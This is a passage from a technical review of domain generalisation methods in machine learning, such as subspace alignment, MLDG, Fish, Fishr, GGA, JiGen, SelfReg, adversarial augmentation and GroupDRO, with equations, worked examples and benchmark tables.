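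One method did succeed, by penalising statistical dependence between the features and the domain, using a kernel measure related to MMD. Its original version applies the penalty within each class. With a penalty weight near 1, the method made the unseen domain indistinguishable from the others, and error fell to 9% on both training and unseen domains. At a weight of 0.1 the error stayed above 70%, and weights above 1 increased the training error because the features collapsed.

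A proposition in the same paper gives two conditions that together guarantee a classifier is perfect on unseen domains: it is perfect on the training domains, and each class has the same feature distribution in the training and unseen domains. The guarantee holds for any class proportions. The learner can check the first condition, but it can check the second only across the training domains.

The results were different on Camelyon17, a set of 450,000 small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, where the task is to detect tumours. Class proportions are equal across hospitals, so label shift can't explain a failure. For every algorithm, the invariance carried over to an unseen hospital, whose features were about as hard to recognise as those from the training hospitals. But the similarity between hospitals' features didn't correlate with the error. For the better models, most of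 the error on unseen hospitals came from the second part in the list, because their tumour and healthy tissue overlapped in feature space and no linear classifier could separate them. This overlap became large and erratic only after the features had grown alike, and that happened under plain ERM as well.

Galstyan and colleagues tested whether features need to be invariant by taking a network pre-trained on ordinary photographs, freezing its features and training only a linear classifier. The hospitals remained easy to tell apart from the features. Error at the test hospital was 7.7%, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch, though the gap at the validation hospital was much smaller (13.8% against 16.4%). A model can therefore generalise well even when its features differ recognisably between domains. The experiment doesn't show that invariance caused the higher error, since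 the two networks also differed in architecture and pre-training, and Galstyan and colleagues call the causal link unclear.

### Discarding features that the unseen domain needs

Aligning features across domains can make them less useful. Suppose a network can recognise an animal in photographs, paintings and cartoons by either its texture or its outline. If outlines differ more than textures between the three styles, an alignment penalty encourages the network to drop outlines, which it can do without raising the training error. The network then fails on sketches, which have outlines but hardly any texture.

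The analysis in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) makes this risk formal. It sets out two conditions without which no predictor can be optimal in every domain. The predictor must be optimal in each training domain, and the representation $\phi$ must keep all the information about the stable features that the input contains. If $\phi_c$ denotes a representation that extracts exactly those features, the second condition is

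$$I(\phi(X);\phi_c(X))=I(X;\phi_c(X)).$$

The representation may also keep other information. But once it has lost part of the stable information, no classifier on top can recover it, and there is some domain where the result is bad. Training error can still be low if the remaining features are enough for the training domains.

The paper's theorem about alignment concerns the first condition and is a version of the trade-off between matching features and low error when class proportions differ. The paper's evidence for lost information comes from a different method, the information bottleneck. With sketches left out of training on PACS, raising the bottleneck's weight from 1 to 100 cut accuracy on sketches from 82.6% to 44.1%, but with photographs left out, accuracy fell only from 97.7% to 97.5%. A strong alignment penalty could plausibly have the same effect, but this experiment didn't test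 one.

As a remedy, the paper proposes subspace representation alignment (SRA), which aligns domains only among inputs that receive the same prediction. Suppose each training domain is a hospital and a predictor is optimal at all of them. Of the patients whose scans it gives an 80% chance of pneumonia, 80% have the disease at each hospital, even if overall rates differ between hospitals. Because class proportions within this group match across hospitals, aligning the group's features no longer conflicts with low error.

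Grouping by exact prediction would produce almost as many groups as images, so SRA learns 16 reference points per class and assigns each image to the nearest one. A clustering loss prevents all the images from being assigned to just a few points. The domain classifier receives the features together with the reference point, and a gradient reversal layer trains $\phi$ as in DANN. The guarantee assumes a predictor that is already optimal in all training domains, but in practice SRA must form its groups while it is still learning that predictor.

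The table gives mean accuracy over five image datasets from DomainBed, with and without SWAD, a form of weight averaging.

| Method | Alone | With SWAD |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.3% | 66.9% |
| DANN | 62.6% | 66.8% |
| CDANN | 62.0% | 66.8% |
| SRA | 64.6% | 67.9% |

SRA beats ERM by 1.3 points on its own and by 1.0 when both use SWAD, while SWAD by itself adds 3.6. The paper's claim that SRA outperforms every baseline on every dataset holds only with SWAD. Without it, DANN does better on VLCS (78.6% against 76.4%) and ERM is marginally ahead on OfficeHome. The ERM row also contains an error, because its VLCS score of 73.5% would give an average of 62.5%, slightly below DANN's, rather than the average reported. SRA adds a clustering loss as well as changing what it aligns, so its lead over DANN can't be credited to the grouping alone.

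*Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (2026) moves further from alignment by scoring parts of a representation on their probability of necessity and sufficiency, which is the chance that the label would occur if the feature were present and would not occur if it were absent. A background that looks the same in every domain would pass an alignment test but score poorly on this one. The paper reports consistent gains on controlled and realistic benchmarks, but estimating what would have happened without a feature requires its own causal assumptions.

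## Does simulating domain changes during training help?

Alignment can make the training domains look alike without making the unseen domain resemble them. Meta-learning methods instead treat some of the training domains as unseen at each training step, and favour updates that also work on those domains. *Learning to Generalize* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known version, meta-learning for domain generalisation (MLDG).

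### A trial step and a test

Each MLDG training step goes as follows.

1. The program splits the training domains at random into two groups. With three domains, it usually holds out one.
2. It computes the average loss $F(\theta)$ on the first group, where $\theta$ stands for all the network's parameters, and takes a trial gradient step, $\theta'=\theta-\alpha\nabla F(\theta)$.
3. It measures the loss $G(\theta')$ on the second group, using the trial parameters.
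4. It discards the trial parameters and updates the original $\theta$ to lower both losses at once.

The objective is therefore

$$\min_\theta\;F(\theta)+\beta\,G\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla F(\theta)\big),$$

where $\beta$ weights the second group. The method adds no parameters and works with any network, but the last step needs second derivatives, because the trial parameters already contain a gradient.

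MetaReg, which Balaji, Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa published in 2018, applies the same idea to regularisation. It learns a penalty on the classifier's weights so that training with it on one domain gives a low loss on another.

### Why this rewards agreement between gradients

For a small step size $\alpha$, the second loss is approximately $G(\theta)-\alpha\,\nabla G(\theta)\cdot\nabla F(\theta)$. Substituting this into the objective gives

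$$F(\theta)+\beta\,G(\theta)-\alpha\beta\,\nabla F(\theta)\cdot\nabla G(\theta).$$

The first two terms correspond to ordinary training on both groups. The third rewards parameters where the two gradients have a large inner product, so that a step that helps one group also helps the other.

Suppose a cow classifier has two weights, one on the animal's shape and one on the background. Two settings of these weights, A and B, have the same total loss over two domains. A negative gradient entry means that raising the corresponding weight would lower the loss.

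| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient in domain 1 (shape, background) | (−1, −2) | (−1, −0.2) |
| Gradient in domain 2 (shape, background) | (−1, 1.5) | (−1, 0.15) |
| Inner product | −2 | 0.97 |
| Change in domain 2's loss after a trial step of 0.1 on domain 1 | +0.2 | −0.097 |

At A, the step that lowers the loss on domain 1 mostly raises the background weight, which increases the loss on domain 2. At B, nearly all of the step changes the shape weight, and both losses fall. The ordinary training objective has the same value at A and B, but with $\beta=1$, the MLDG objective is about 0.3 lower at B.

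The inner product also depends on the gradients' lengths. Doubling both gradients quadruples it, so the term can reward steep places where neither domain's loss is near its minimum. Li and colleagues replaced it with the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which ignores length, but this scored 68.4% on PACS, below the original's 70.0%.

### What MLDG achieved in its first tests

In a toy problem with nine domains, the true class boundary was a diagonal line that bent differently in each domain. A small network trained on pooled data from eight of the domains learned one of the bends, while the MLDG boundary was almost straight.

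The main test was PACS, with AlexNet, an image network from 2012. Each column shows accuracy on the style left out of training.

| Training | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled (ERM) | 64.9% | 64.3% | 86.7% | 53.1% | 67.2% |
| MLDG without the trial step ($\alpha=0$) | 64.4% | 65.4% | 86.7% | 55.3% | 67.9% |
| MLDG | 66.2% | 66.9% | 88.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% |

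The method in the middle row keeps the split but skips the trial step, measuring both losses at the same parameters. Its result shows that about three quarters of the gain came from the trial step. The gain was largest on sketches, the hardest style. But the best earlier method had already reached 69.2%, and the results include no measure of spread between runs. DomainBed's later test with a stronger network found no average advantage over ERM.

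Li and colleagues also trained a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart, treating each pole length as a domain. On unseen lengths, MLDG scored 165 out of 200, compared with 97 for pooled training. The pooled scores varied widely, with a spread of 73, and training on a single random length scored higher than pooling, at 134.

### Fish: taking the domains in turn

Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, made the inner product the explicit goal. If $g_e$ is the gradient of the risk in domain $e$ and there are $m$ training domains, their objective is

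$$\min_\theta\;\frac1m\sum_e R^e(\theta)-\gamma\,\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{e<e'}g_e\cdot g_{e'} .$$

Minimising this directly again requires second derivatives. Their algorithm, Fish, avoids them by copying the network, taking one ordinary gradient step on the copy for each domain in random order, and then moving the original parameters part of the way towards the copy's.

With two domains, it is easy to see why this works. After a step on domain 1, the copy sits at $\theta-\alpha g_1$, where domain 2's gradient is roughly $g_2-\alpha H_2g_1$. Here $H_2$ is the matrix of second derivatives of domain 2's risk. Averaged over the two possible orders, the copy's total movement is

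$$-\alpha(g_1+g_2)+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,(H_2g_1+H_1g_2).$$

The last bracket is the gradient of $g_1\cdot g_2$. The copy therefore moves in a direction that lowers both losses and, more weakly, raises the inner product. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, Fish was about ten times faster than the direct method.

They tested Fish on images of squares and ovals, using a different pair of colours for the two shapes in each training domain. In the test images, colour did not predict shape. Every method reached 100% accuracy in training. On the test images, Fish passed 90% with ten training domains, while ERM stayed close to chance until there were about 20 and reached 95% only with 40 or more. With enough domains, ERM therefore learned to recognise shape without any special method, because memorising dozens of colour pairs is harder than learning two shapes.

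Running Fish on randomly mixed batches instead of one domain at a time lowered accuracy with ten domains from 100% to 50%, so the domain labels were essential there. They mattered much less on natural images, where random grouping lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on PACS and 2.1 on OfficeHome, and did not lower it on VLCS. Fish averaged 67.1% across the seven DomainBed datasets, compared with 67.0% for ERM.

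### Fishr: matching the spread of gradients

Fish compares average gradients, which hide how much individual examples within a domain disagree. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021), in *Fishr*, match the variances instead. For each domain they compute the gradient of every example separately and take the variance of each entry, which gives a vector $v_e$. With $\bar v$ as the mean of these vectors over the domains, the training objective is

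$$\min_\theta\;\frac1m\sum_e R^e(\theta)+\lambda\,\frac1m\sum_e\|v_e-\bar v\|^2 .$$

To save memory they usually compute this only for the final classifier's weights.

The variance is useful because, near the end of training, it approximates the curvature of the loss, meaning how fast the loss rises when a parameter moves. Suppose the curvature along one parameter is 1 in domain A and 100 in domain B. A change that raises A's loss by only 0.01 raises B's by 1. Two solutions that look equally good in A can perform very differently in B, and Ramé and colleagues argue that such solutions combine separate strategies for separate domains. Matching the variances makes the curvatures more similar.

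Fishr also makes the domains' risks more similar. For the classifier's constant term, the variance penalty compares the domains' mean squared errors, much as V-REx compares their losses. Fishr should therefore share V-REx's weakness when some domains are noisier than others. Ramé and colleagues report that Fishr was the best method on DomainBed at the time and the only one to beat ERM on all five of the benchmark's real-image datasets.

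Like IRMv1, all these methods have little effect on a network that fits its training data almost perfectly, because every example's gradient is then close to zero.

### Agreeing gradients and a shared optimum

IRM requires one classifier to be optimal in every domain, given the features it receives. Agreement between gradients is a different condition, as the earlier regression with one cause and one effect shows. The predictor is $aX_1+bX_2$, where $X_1$ causes the target and the target causes $X_2$, and the training domains have $v=10$ and $v=20$. The gradients below are with respect to $(a,b)$.

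| Predictor | Gradient, $v=10$ | Gradient, $v=20$ | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training, $a=b=0$ | (−20, −40) | (−40, −80) | 1 |
| IRM's solution, $a=1$, $b=0$ | (0, −20) | (0, −40) | 1 |
| ERM's solution, $a\approx0.06$, $b\approx0.94$ | (0, 0.63) | (0, −0.63) | −1 |

At the start, the two domains' gradients point in exactly the same direction, and following them raises the weight on the unstable feature $X_2$ twice as fast as the weight on $X_1$. At IRM's solution they again point in exactly the same direction, away from that solution. It is still a solution for IRM because its representation has discarded $X_2$, so only the gradient for $X_1$ matters, and that gradient is zero in both domains. The gradients conflict only around ERM's solution, after nearly all the weight has gone to $X_2$, and by then they are small.

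Gradient agreement can therefore expose a feature that helps in one training domain and is useless or harmful in another, such as the colours in the test with squares and ovals. It is poorly suited to the case IRM was designed for, where a feature helps in every training domain but by different amounts, as colour does in Colored MNIST. Fishr is more likely than Fish to work in this case, because a predictor that uses colour has different risks in the two training domains, and Ramé and colleagues report success on that dataset.

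### Gradient-Guided Annealing

*Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* (Ballas and Diou, 2025) introduces GGA, a more recent method that seeks agreement between domain gradients only early in training. GGA starts from a pre-trained network and trains it normally for a short while, typically 100 steps. For each of the next 100 or so batches, it tries 250 tiny random changes to the parameters. It keeps a change if the cosine similarity between domain gradients rises and the loss doesn't rise by 0.1 or more. After these batches, ordinary training resumes.

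They justify this with a necessary condition. If a model's predictions depend only on class features, and those features have the same distribution in every domain, then the expected gradients must match. But the regression above shows that gradients can also match while a model is learning an unstable feature.

These are their accuracies on OfficeHome, a dataset of 65 kinds of everyday object in four visual styles, next to the averages over five datasets. They took most of the scores for other methods from earlier papers.

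| Method | OfficeHome | Five-dataset average |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | 64.3% | 61.6% |
| ERM | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| MLDG | 66.8% | 63.6% |
| GGA | 68.5% | 66.3% |
| CORAL | 68.7% | 64.5% |
| SAM | 69.6% | 64.5% |

GGA beat ERM by 2.0 points on OfficeHome and by 2.4 on average. But on OfficeHome it scored slightly below CORAL and further below SAM, which looks for parameters around which the loss stays low. SAM doesn't use domain labels, so gains of this size evidently don't require agreement between domains. Ballas and Diou also ran the search at different stages of training on different datasets, which gave GGA some tuning that the methods whose scores were copied may not have had.

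Adding GGA to other methods usually helped, raising MLDG by 1.2 points on average over four datasets. IRM was the main exception and lost 2.1 points. Ballas and Diou suggest that IRM can't recover from the random changes because it is designed to lower the loss in each domain rather than to increase agreement between pairs of domains. They didn't test this, but the regression example gives reason to expect the two goals to conflict.

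### How many domains are enough?

Holding out a training domain imitates the real test only if the unseen domain resembles the ones held out. Gholamzadeh Khoee, Yu and Feldt (2024), in *Domain generalization through meta-learning*, state meta-learning's usual assumption that all tasks come from a single distribution, and warn that the approach often needs many diverse tasks. With three training domains, there are only three ways to hold one out. The network also trains on each held-out domain in other steps, so the simulated shift is milder than the real one.

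Good results on a few domains are weak evidence that a classifier will do well on others. Suppose a classifier does badly at 30% of all hospitals. It still has a 34% chance ($0.7^3$) of doing well at three hospitals chosen at random, and a 17% chance at five. Nine are needed to bring the chance below 5%. These figures apply to one classifier fixed in advance, but training searches a huge family of classifiers, many of which may suit the training hospitals by luck.

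*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* measures the effect of that search with the domain shattering dimension. With an error limit of 30% and a margin of 5 points, for example, a set of domains is "shattered" if, for every subset, the family contains a classifier with error below 25% on the domains in that subset and above 30% on all the others. Shattering two hospitals takes four classifiers: one good at both, one at neither, one at only the first, and one at only the second. The dimension $d$ is the size of the largest shattered set. When it is large, success at some hospitals is weak evidence of success at the rest.

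Suppose that the $n$ training domains are independent draws from the population and that some classifier in the family stays comfortably below the error limit everywhere. Choosing the classifier with the lowest worst-case training error then works, in the sense that, with high probability, the share of the population where it exceeds the limit is at most of order

$$\frac{d\,\log^2 n}{n}.$$

Pooling the data can fail. If one classifier has 30% error in every domain, and another has 0% error in half the domains and 50% in the other half, ERM picks the second because its average error is 25%.

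A nearly matching lower bound shows that the need for domains is real, at least in the worst case. With the constants from its proof, three training domains and a dimension of six are enough to rule out any general guarantee of failing on less than an eighth of the population. The dimension is at most proportional to the family's VC dimension, for a fixed margin, and can be as small as 1 if all the domains are similar. Nobody knows its value for a neural network on photographs, as it is generally hard to compute. The theory can't say how many styles PACS would need, but PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome leave three domains for training and DomainNet leaves five, so a guarantee would require the remaining domains to be very similar in this sense. (Rosenfeld and colleagues' requirement for IRM, more domains than spurious features, counts something else: how many domains it takes to expose every unstable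 combination.)

Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, dropped the assumption of a common population and let an adversary choose both the training domains and the test domain. No absolute guarantee is then possible, since the training hospitals could all be identical and the next one entirely different. Instead, they compare the learned model with all the classifiers in the family whose error is below a set limit in every training domain, and require it to do about as well on the new domain as the worst of these does there. The less informative the training domains are, the weaker this guarantee is, because the worst of these classifiers may then do badly on the new domain.

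For fixed error limits, the number of labelled examples this takes grows like $kV$, where $k$ is the number of training domains and $V$ the VC dimension. If the comparison also includes classifiers that fail in a small share $q$ of the training domains, the number falls to about $V/q$, whatever $k$ is. This reduces only the number of labels needed. When the domains do come from a population, the number of domains must still grow with the domain shattering dimension. In the worst case, labelled examples from the new hospital don't help until there are enough to learn from that hospital alone.

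These guarantees apply to learners that compare errors domain by domain, not to MLDG or Fish. Wang and colleagues wrote in their survey that meta-learning does well when there are very many domains, but Shi and colleagues' results suggest otherwise. On camera-trap images from 324 sites, Fish scored 22.0 on a measure that weights all species equally, against 25.1 for their own ERM run and 31.0 for the ERM run published with the benchmark. On reviews by 7,676 Amazon customers, Fish was no better than ERM. Shi and colleagues attribute these results to the large number of domains and call this a common weakness of domain generalisation methods, though they didn't test the effect of varying that number on these datasets.

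## Do self-supervised tasks and adversarial inputs help?

Meta-learning and gradient matching compare training domains, so they need several domains and a record of which domain each example came from. Self-supervised methods add a training task whose answers come from the images themselves, such as putting the shuffled pieces of an image back in order. Adversarial methods alter the training images to make them harder to classify. Both approaches can work with a single training domain.

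### Putting shuffled tiles in order

Carlucci, D'Innocente and colleagues (2019) presented JiGen in *Domain Generalization by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*. The method trains one network to classify objects and solve jigsaw puzzles at the same time.

1. The program cuts each training image into a 3 × 3 grid. Nine tiles can be arranged in 362,880 ways, of which it uses 30 that differ from one another in as many positions as possible. The correct order is one of the 30.
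2. It shuffles the tiles of some images and reassembles each into a picture of the original size.
3. The network predicts the object from the unshuffled images, and the number of the arrangement from all of them.

The two tasks share the representation $\phi$. If $w$ is the object classifier, $v$ is the arrangement classifier and $\tilde x_k$ is an image with its tiles in arrangement $p_k$, the objective is

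$$\min_{\phi,w,v}\;\sum_i \ell\big(w(\phi(x_i)),y_i\big)+\alpha\sum_k \ell\big(v(\phi(\tilde x_k)),p_k\big).$$

Both losses are cross-entropy, and neither uses domain labels. Carlucci and colleagues used held-out data from the training domains to choose $\alpha$ and the share of shuffled images. After training, they used only $w$.

The argument for JiGen is that an object's parts keep the same arrangement across styles. A giraffe's head is above its legs in both a photograph and a sketch, so features that locate heads and legs help to order the tiles in either style. A painting's brushwork looks much the same in all nine tiles, so it gives little help with their order. Training on the puzzle should therefore make the network rely more on shape than on texture.

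However, the network can also solve the puzzle by matching lines and colours across the edges of tiles, without recognising anything. Carlucci and colleagues turned a random 10% of tiles grey, which makes colour matching less reliable but leaves the lines. The network can also use the layout of the scenery. Grass is usually at the bottom of a photograph, so a feature that detects grass helps to order the tiles, and the objective doesn't penalise the object classifier for using that feature too.

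These are the mean accuracies on unseen domains, with AlexNet or the newer ResNet-18:

| Dataset | Network | ERM | JiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | AlexNet | 71.5% | 73.4% |
| PACS | ResNet-18 | 79.1% | 80.5% |
| VLCS | AlexNet | 72.7% | 73.2% |
| OfficeHome | ResNet-18 | 60.5% | 61.2% |

With AlexNet on PACS, accuracy on sketches rose from 60.0% to 65.2%, while accuracy on photographs fell from 90.0% to 89.0%. The gain was smallest on VLCS, whose four domains all consist of photographs. This pattern fits the idea that the puzzle helps with changes of style.

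The gains are small compared with the variation in published ERM results. Carlucci and colleagues list ERM results from five papers for AlexNet on PACS, ranging from 65.3% to 71.5%. JiGen's gain of 1.9 points is less than a third of that range. Their own ERM result was the highest of the five and beat every earlier domain generalisation method in their comparison, the best of which scored 71.2%. They average each of their figures over three runs and report no measure of spread.

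Predicting how far an image has been rotated raised accuracy to only 72.1%, perhaps because cartoons and sketches often show objects at odd angles. Puzzles were useful as a supplement to object labels but not as a replacement for them. Pre-training on puzzles alone scored 59.4%, compared with 62.7% for pre-training the same architecture on labelled objects. Adding puzzles to the labelled training of that architecture raised its score to 64.9%.

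### Pulling together images of one class

Contrastive learning usually trains a network to give similar features to two altered copies of one image, and different features to different images. *SelfReg* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2021) keeps only the part that makes features similar, and applies it to different images of the same class. Despite its name, SelfReg therefore needs class labels, which makes it closer to class-wise alignment than to JiGen.

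Let $z_i=\phi(x_i)$ be the features of an image, and $z_{j}$ those of another image of the same class, chosen at random from the same batch. The basic loss is

$$L_{ind}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|z_i-h(z_j)\|^2 ,$$

where $h$ is a small extra network. A companion loss replaces $h(z_j)$ with a random blend, $\gamma h(z_i)+(1-\gamma)h(z_j)$. SelfReg applies both losses to the features and to the class scores, and adds them to the classification loss. Giving every image the same features could make the pair losses zero. The extra network $h$ is there to prevent this, and the classification loss also works against it, because it requires the classes to stay apart.

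Without $h$, it is easy to see what the loss penalises. Take two equally common domains in which a class has mean features $m_1$ and $m_2$, and let $\bar V$ be the average variance of the class within a domain, summed over all features. The expected squared distance between two random images of the class is

$$2\bar V+\tfrac12\|m_1-m_2\|^2 .$$

The term with the means measures the difference between domains. If texture distinguishes photographed dogs from sketched ones, the network can shrink this term by dropping texture and keeping outline, so the loss may favour shape over style. The term with $\bar V$ also penalises differences within a domain, such as between breeds of dog.

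The loss does not help in this way against a spurious feature that correlates with the class in every training domain. In Colored MNIST's pooled training data, two images with the same label share a colour about 75% of the time, but their digits fall in the same half of the range (0–4 or 5–9) only about 63% of the time. Pulling same-label pairs together therefore favours colour.

Kim and colleagues tested their method on PACS with ResNet-18, averaging 20 runs for each test domain. ERM scored 81.1%. Applying the pair loss to the class scores raised accuracy to 82.6%, and the rest of the method raised it to 83.1%. Weight averaging and a schedule for introducing the domains added another 0.6 points.

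Most of that lead disappeared when Kim and colleagues ran SelfReg in DomainBed without weight averaging or the schedule. SelfReg scored 85.6% on PACS, compared with 85.5% for DomainBed's ERM. Averaged over all seven datasets, SelfReg scored 67.3%, ERM 66.6% and CORAL 67.5%. SelfReg's largest gain over ERM was on DomainNet (42.8% against 40.9%).

### Features learned without labels

JiGen and SelfReg also train on class labels. In *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) asked whether features learned without labels hold up better. When two features predict the label equally well, supervised training can learn only one of them, whereas a task based on the whole input favours learning both.

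Shi and colleagues tested this on pictures that join a handwritten digit to a photograph. In the training domain, a 0 always appears with a car and a 1 with a plane. In the test domain the pairing is random, and the classifier must name the vehicle. Another artificial dataset has coloured shapes whose colour reveals the shape during training but not at test. They also used two realistic datasets, Camelyon17's tissue images and FMoW's satellite images from five continents, and made versions of both in which the domain predicts the label during training.

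They froze each trained network and fitted a new linear classifier to its features, using labelled examples from the *test* domain. This measures what information the features contain, but domain generalisation doesn't allow training on labelled test-domain examples. They also report how much more accurate this classifier was than one fitted to the training domain. Subtracting that gain gives the accuracy of the classifier fitted to the training domain, which is the relevant figure for domain generalisation and is shown in the last two columns of the table. The self-supervised figures are averages over three methods (SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL). The FMoW figures are accuracies on the worst-scoring group of images.

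| Dataset | Self-supervised, classifier fitted to test domain | Supervised, classifier fitted to test domain | Self-supervised, classifier fitted to training domain | Supervised, classifier fitted to training domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and vehicle | 86.1% | 51.5% | 51.3% | 50.7% |
| Coloured shapes | 82.7% | 44.0% | 33.4% | 33.3% |
| Camelyon17 | 89.8% | 86.8% | 81.0% | 79.4% |
| Camelyon17, label tied to domain | 80.9% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 67.5% |
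| FMoW | 29.6% | 35.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| FMoW, label tied to domain | 26.9% | 25.7% | 19.7% | 20.4% |

On the artificial datasets, self-supervised features retain information about the vehicle and the shape, while supervised features have mostly lost it. But when the classifier is trained only on the training domain, both kinds of features do no better than random guessing between two vehicles or among three shapes. The training labels don't determine whether the digit or the vehicle matters, so a classifier fitted to them uses the easier feature even when the other is available.

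On the realistic data, when no test-domain labels are used, self-supervised features have a sizeable lead only on the altered Camelyon17, where the supervised results varied by 6 to 8 points between runs. On the original FMoW, supervised features were 6 points better. Shi and colleagues emphasise that self-supervised accuracy fell less between domains, by 9.1 points on FMoW compared with 37.7. But their figures imply in-distribution accuracies of about 39% for the self-supervised model and 73% for the supervised one, so the supervised model fell from a much higher starting point and still did better on the new domain.

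Later work doesn't support a general advantage either. *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) compares SimCLR with a supervised model trained on the same altered copies of small photographs. SimCLR's accuracy fell much faster when the test images contained fog, frost or other corruptions, in some cases from about 80% to 40%. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) compares two self-supervised losses and finds that the model with higher accuracy in distribution did at least as well under shift. Better results on new domains may therefore reflect better features overall rather than any special robustness.

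The type of self-supervised task also matters. *MC-PanDA++* (2026) reports that, in image segmentation with models trained only on the source domain, networks pre-trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images were consistently weaker than DINOv2, which learns by matching the output of a second network. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that DINOv2's successor did better still on altered versions of the ImageNet photograph collection, with accuracy on sketches rising from 65.4% to 71.3%. DINOv3 is also a larger model than DINOv2, so this comparison is weak evidence about self-supervision itself and better evidence about large-scale pre-training.

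### Altering images to raise the loss

Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, generate new training images by changing existing ones in whatever way most increases the loss. If $P_0$ is the training distribution, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{P:\,D_\theta(P,P_0)\le\rho}\;\mathbb E_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f_\theta(X),Y)\big].$$

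The maximisation looks for the worst distribution within a distance $\rho$ of the training data, and the minimisation finds the parameters that do best on it. The distance $D_\theta$ is the lowest average cost of turning one distribution into the other, where moving an example $(x,y)$ to $(x',y')$ costs

$$\tfrac12\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|^2\ \text{ if } y=y',\qquad \infty\ \text{ if } y\ne y'.$$

The cost depends on features because pixel differences are a poor measure of how much an image's meaning has changed. Colouring a grey digit alters a large share of the pixels but leaves the digit the same. In tests with other settings equal, measuring distance in feature space gave better results on new domains than measuring it in pixel space.

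Searching over all distributions is impractical, so Volpi and colleagues replace the limit $\rho$ with a penalty of weight $\gamma$. The problem then splits into a separate search for each image:

$$\max_{x'}\;\ell(f_\theta(x'),y)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|^2 .$$

For handwritten digits, the procedure is as follows.

1. Train the network for 100 steps.
2. Copy the training images, and change the pixels of each copy in 15 gradient steps that increase the expression above. Each copy keeps its label.
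3. Add the altered copies to the training set.
4. Repeat these steps $K$ times, then continue training on the enlarged set.

The search needs only one training domain because it builds difficult domains from $P_0$ instead of comparing real ones. But a single domain can't show which features are spurious. For a large $\gamma$, the search moves the features by approximately $\nabla_z\ell/\gamma$, where $z=\phi(x)$. With two classes and a linear final layer, this gradient is proportional to the classifier's weights. If the classifier gives background twice the weight of shape, the search changes the background feature twice as much, which helps correct the reliance on background. But if the classifier relies mainly on shape, the search mainly changes the shape feature.

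Volpi and colleagues trained on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested on four other digit datasets. The table shows accuracy with $\gamma=1$.

| Test dataset | ERM | One round ($K=1$) | Four rounds ($K=4$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.3% | 28.4% | 33.5% |
| MNIST-M (digits on photographs) | 54.8% | 55.7% | 58.4% |
| SYN (synthetic digits) | 40.6% | 41.8% | 44.1% |
| USPS (scanned handwriting) | 78.9% | 77.8% | 76.8% |

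Four rounds raised accuracy by 3.5 to 5.2 points on the three datasets that look unlike MNIST, and lowered it by about 2 points on USPS, which resembles MNIST. Volpi and colleagues attribute the loss to training for the worst case, which reduces accuracy somewhat on domains close to the original.

The penalty $\gamma$ is supposed to control how far the altered images may move, but raising it from one millionth to 10,000 had little consistent effect. Accuracy on SVHN after four rounds stayed between 30.4% and 34.6%, possibly because 15 gradient steps limit the changes whatever the penalty. When Carlucci and colleagues repeated the test with JiGen, results were clearly better on SVHN and similar on MNIST-M. The puzzle therefore also works with one training domain, and may handle at least the shift to SVHN better.

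Results were more variable on computer-generated street scenes, where the task was to label every pixel and the score measured the overlap between predicted and true regions. For models trained on a highway at night, mean overlap across five conditions in a New York-like city rose from 11.7% with ERM to 20.5%. For models trained on that city in spring, overlap on the highway fell from 15.8% with ERM to 13.5%.

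### Shifts that altered images don't cover

The infinite cost of changing a label rules out any change in class proportions. Suppose 30% of the training patients have pneumonia, but 70% of patients at another hospital do. Turning one distribution into the other would require relabelling patients, so the second hospital is infinitely far from the training data and no choice of $\rho$ includes it.

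The method also assumes that altering an image doesn't change its correct label. A search limited to small changes may never turn a photograph into a sketch, but a limit loose enough to allow that may also let a 3 become an 8 while keeping the label "3". The feature distance is meant to prevent this, but the features come from the network being trained. If that network relies on colour, changing the digit may move the features less than changing the colour does. If the correct labels change in a new domain, the network still learns the old ones from the altered images.

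### Putting weight on the worst domain

GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, applies the same worst-case idea to data that already exist. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training data into $m$ groups and minimise the loss on the worst mixture of them:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{q}\;\sum_{g=1}^{m}q_g\,R^g(\theta),\qquad q_g\ge0,\quad \sum_g q_g=1 .$$

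In domain generalisation, each group is usually a training domain. The algorithm keeps one weight $q_g$ per domain and raises the weights of domains with high losses:

$$q_g\;\leftarrow\;\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta R^g}}{\sum_{k}q_k\,e^{\eta R^k}} .$$

It then takes a gradient step on the network, with each domain's loss multiplied by its weight.

Suppose three domains start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and the step size $\eta$ is 1. The exponentials of the losses are 1.22, 1.49 and 2.46, and dividing each by their sum, 5.17, gives weights of about 0.24, 0.29 and 0.48. If the losses stayed the same, a second update would give 0.15, 0.23 and 0.62, and after ten updates the hardest domain would have more than 99% of the weight. In practice, that domain's loss usually falls as the network trains on it, so the weights can shift towards another domain.

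A domain can also be hard because its labels are wrong or its images are uninformative. In that case, training would not lower its loss, and GroupDRO would keep shifting weight to it from domains where the network could still learn. V-REx has a similar weakness.

### Why only mixtures are covered

The worst mixture is always a single domain, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest member:

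$$\sum_g q_g R^g(\theta)\;\le\;\max_g R^g(\theta).$$

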